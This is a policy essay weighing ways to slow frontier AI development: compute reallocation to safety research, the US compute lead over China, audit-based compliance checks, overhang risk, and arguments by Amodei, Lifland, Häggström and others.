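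A company may not need to slow down to do more safety research. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a company that divides its computing power among capability research, safety research and customers. A regulator tries to lower the risk of catastrophe while limiting how much service customers lose and how long each advance can be delayed. In the model, moving computing power from customers to safety research, mostly early on, cuts the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% when the starting risk is lower. Of the rules Gan tested that also cut capability research, the best lowers the probability by at most one more percentage point.

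On this evidence, companies' safety measures matter more than a slightly later date for the next model. The limit on delay excluded a long slowdown from the start, so the result is not evidence against one. In Gan's model of racing companies, a shared rule that added more than four years lowered the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 6%.

*How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* argues that nobody knows in advance when extra time will be most valuable. A pause that comes too early stops development when safety researchers can learn relatively little, and it may not add any time to the critical period. A limit that regulators can tighten or loosen as they learn more avoids part of this problem. Amodei replies that the useful period has already begun. METR found that the pace at Anthropic had roughly doubled, so waiting for a better moment is risky because the critical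 period could pass before a legislature acts.

Lifland doubts that a slowdown of a year or two is long enough. He thinks researchers are not that close to knowing with high confidence how to align a superintelligent AI, even if the companies use AI to speed up safety research. If he is right, a short slowdown is still worthwhile for improving security or negotiating a longer one, but it will not solve the main problem of alignment.

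### Whether rivals would close the lead

Unlike a voluntary delay, a law that covered every frontier developer in the United States would mostly resolve the worry about domestic competitors, but foreign developers could continue. Amodei estimates that US companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. If Chinese companies kept their present pace, a delay of 3.5 to 5 months would use up 29% to 83% of that lead, and a delay of a year would use up all of it.

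Chinese companies might not keep up their pace if American companies slowed down, because they learn partly from American models. One method is distillation, in which they train their own models on the answers of American ones. Lifland and colleagues argue that slower progress in the United States would leave them with weaker models to copy and fewer new algorithms to steal. But Chinese companies could still catch up during an American pause, and their dependence on American models would only make it harder to get ahead.

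Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, argues that a few months of research is the wrong measure of the US lead over China. The United States has about nine times as much AI computing power, which turns more directly into research as AI does more of the work. The difference between individual companies can be just as large. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing in 2025 as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined.

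A rough calculation shows how much slowing this advantage would allow. If the United States has 9 units of computing power and China has 1, American companies could cut research from 64% to 15% of their computing power and still have 1.35 units for it. China would have 0.64 units if it kept its research at 64%, so the United States would still have about twice as much computing power for research.

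Parrack considers the objection that China might pool its computing power while the United States cannot. If five American companies shared the 1.35 units equally, each would have 0.27, less than half of what a single Chinese project could use. Parrack also notes that export controls on advanced chips could fail, which would shrink the nine-to-one ratio. A waiting period of 60 to 90 days therefore seems short enough to preserve the American lead on either measure. A strict cap seems likely to preserve it only if the government watches Chinese progress closely and can loosen the cap quickly.

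### Whether anyone can check compliance

Companies will not slow down for long if they suspect their competitors of cheating. Lifland (2026) argues in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that almost every form of pacing depends on knowing what a company's chips are doing. Even a waiting period depends on this, because a company could obey the rule on the chips that auditors watch and run the new model on others.

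Larsen and Dean propose a checking system in which the company logs every job on its chips, with details such as who started it, which model ran and how long it took. The company then classifies each job by whether it helped make AI more capable, using AI for most of the sorting and people for the rest. It publishes the totals, and an outside auditor verifies them. To check compliance with a waiting period, the auditor could search the same log for research jobs that the new model carried out before the period ended.

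The proposal's website, Dean and Larsen's *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (2026), suggests a public report every two weeks, with descriptions of perhaps 30 randomly chosen projects that the company says do not advance capabilities. Dean and Larsen admit that the basic system is too weak to verify a real slowdown. A company under pressure could rent chips elsewhere or describe capability research as something else. With additional checks, they think auditors could limit the error to about 6%. If that means 6% of all the company's computing power, a company reporting the permitted 15% could really be using 21%, which is 40% more than the rule allows.

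An error of that size would weaken a cap but not make it useless, since 21% is still about a third of 64%. A waiting period is more vulnerable to small violations. A new model might need only a few percent of a large company's chips to design important experiments, which older models could then run within the rules.

A domestic system would not make a foreign government open its data centers to auditors, and Amodei says that coordination with authoritarian states has to take the difficulty of verification seriously. The system could still help American negotiators, who would have a tested method to offer and could show that their own companies were following it.

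### Whether progress would jump when the limit ends

Some critics expect progress delayed by a slowdown to arrive all at once later, a problem called overhang. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* argues that a limit on training compute leads to rapid progress later only if the limit ends suddenly, either because the government lifts it or because companies evade it, and if progress can catch up to where it would otherwise have been.

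Whether the second condition is met depends on the measure. Anthropic's delayed training run should catch up almost completely, which is why Lifland's estimate of the time gained is so small. After a full pause, companies could use all the chips built in the meantime. If the chip supply doubled every year, a two-year pause could end with a training run four times as large as any before it. Reviewers would then face one very large increase in capability instead of several smaller ones.

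When a waiting period ends, companies can immediately use their newest model for research, but they still have to do the experiments it would have done during the wait. If a cap on the share of computing power used for research were lifted, a company that went from 15% back to 64% would have about four times as much for research overnight. It would not recover the lost progress immediately, but its research would speed up considerably.

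Governments can control how a limit ends more easily than what companies accumulate while it lasts. They could raise a cap by a few percentage points every few months and stop raising it if reviewers fell behind. This gradual approach would not work if the limit ended suddenly, for example because a court struck it down or a rival broke an agreement, so regulators would need a plan for a sudden end before they imposed the limit.

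### How far to slow down

Amodei wants to slow AI development but considers stopping it infeasible and undesirable. He says that authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and that people would lose its benefits or wait longer for them, and he believes that companies can build it safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Amodei gives no argument for his claim that careful work can make the risks very small. This is the weakest part of Amodei's position, because the right amount of slowing depends on how hard alignment turns out to be, and a 60-day waiting period changes little if alignment takes ten years.

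The AI Futures Project would have the United States pause AI research as soon as possible, then try hard to negotiate an international slowdown with China. Lifland thinks very low risk requires many years of slower progress, far more than the American lead would allow. If negotiations failed and China seemed determined to race, the United States would resume development as slowly as it could without losing. The pause is meant partly to show China that the United States is serious, but China might use the time to catch up while prolonging the talks. The plan therefore depends on noticing this early enough to resume. It also depends on a president willing to order the pause, and Trump has rejected much weaker measures.

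Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, thinks Anthropic should stop even if nobody else does. He compares the company to a driver near the Grand Canyon in thick fog who slows from 90 to 85 kilometers an hour. If six more generations of models lead to an AI that nobody can control, a 14-day wait before each one would delay that AI by 84 days, assuming no progress happens during the waits. In the simplified example above, where older models keep working, six waits would gain only about 38 days, which strengthens his complaint.

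Häggström's case for stopping alone is harder to judge. He argues that anyone on course to destroy the world should take every chance to delay it, whatever others do. In Gan's model of the race, one company slowing alone still lowers the risk somewhat. But a company that stopped completely would lose influence over its competitors and access to the newest models for safety research. We can only guess whether its example would persuade governments to act.

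David Sacks, the Trump adviser who regarded the safety problem as largely solved after the White House accord, opposes any slowdown. He argues that it would help America's adversaries and might benefit the companies that already lead the industry. Parrack's figures are a much better reply to the concern about adversaries if the delay is short than if it is long. The concern about leading companies is stronger against a pact they write for themselves, which would make each safer from being overtaken, than against a legal cap that applies only to the largest developers. Such a cap would hold back the leaders while smaller companies caught up, and in Larsen and Dean's example it would raise the share of computing power that serves customers from 19% to 51%.
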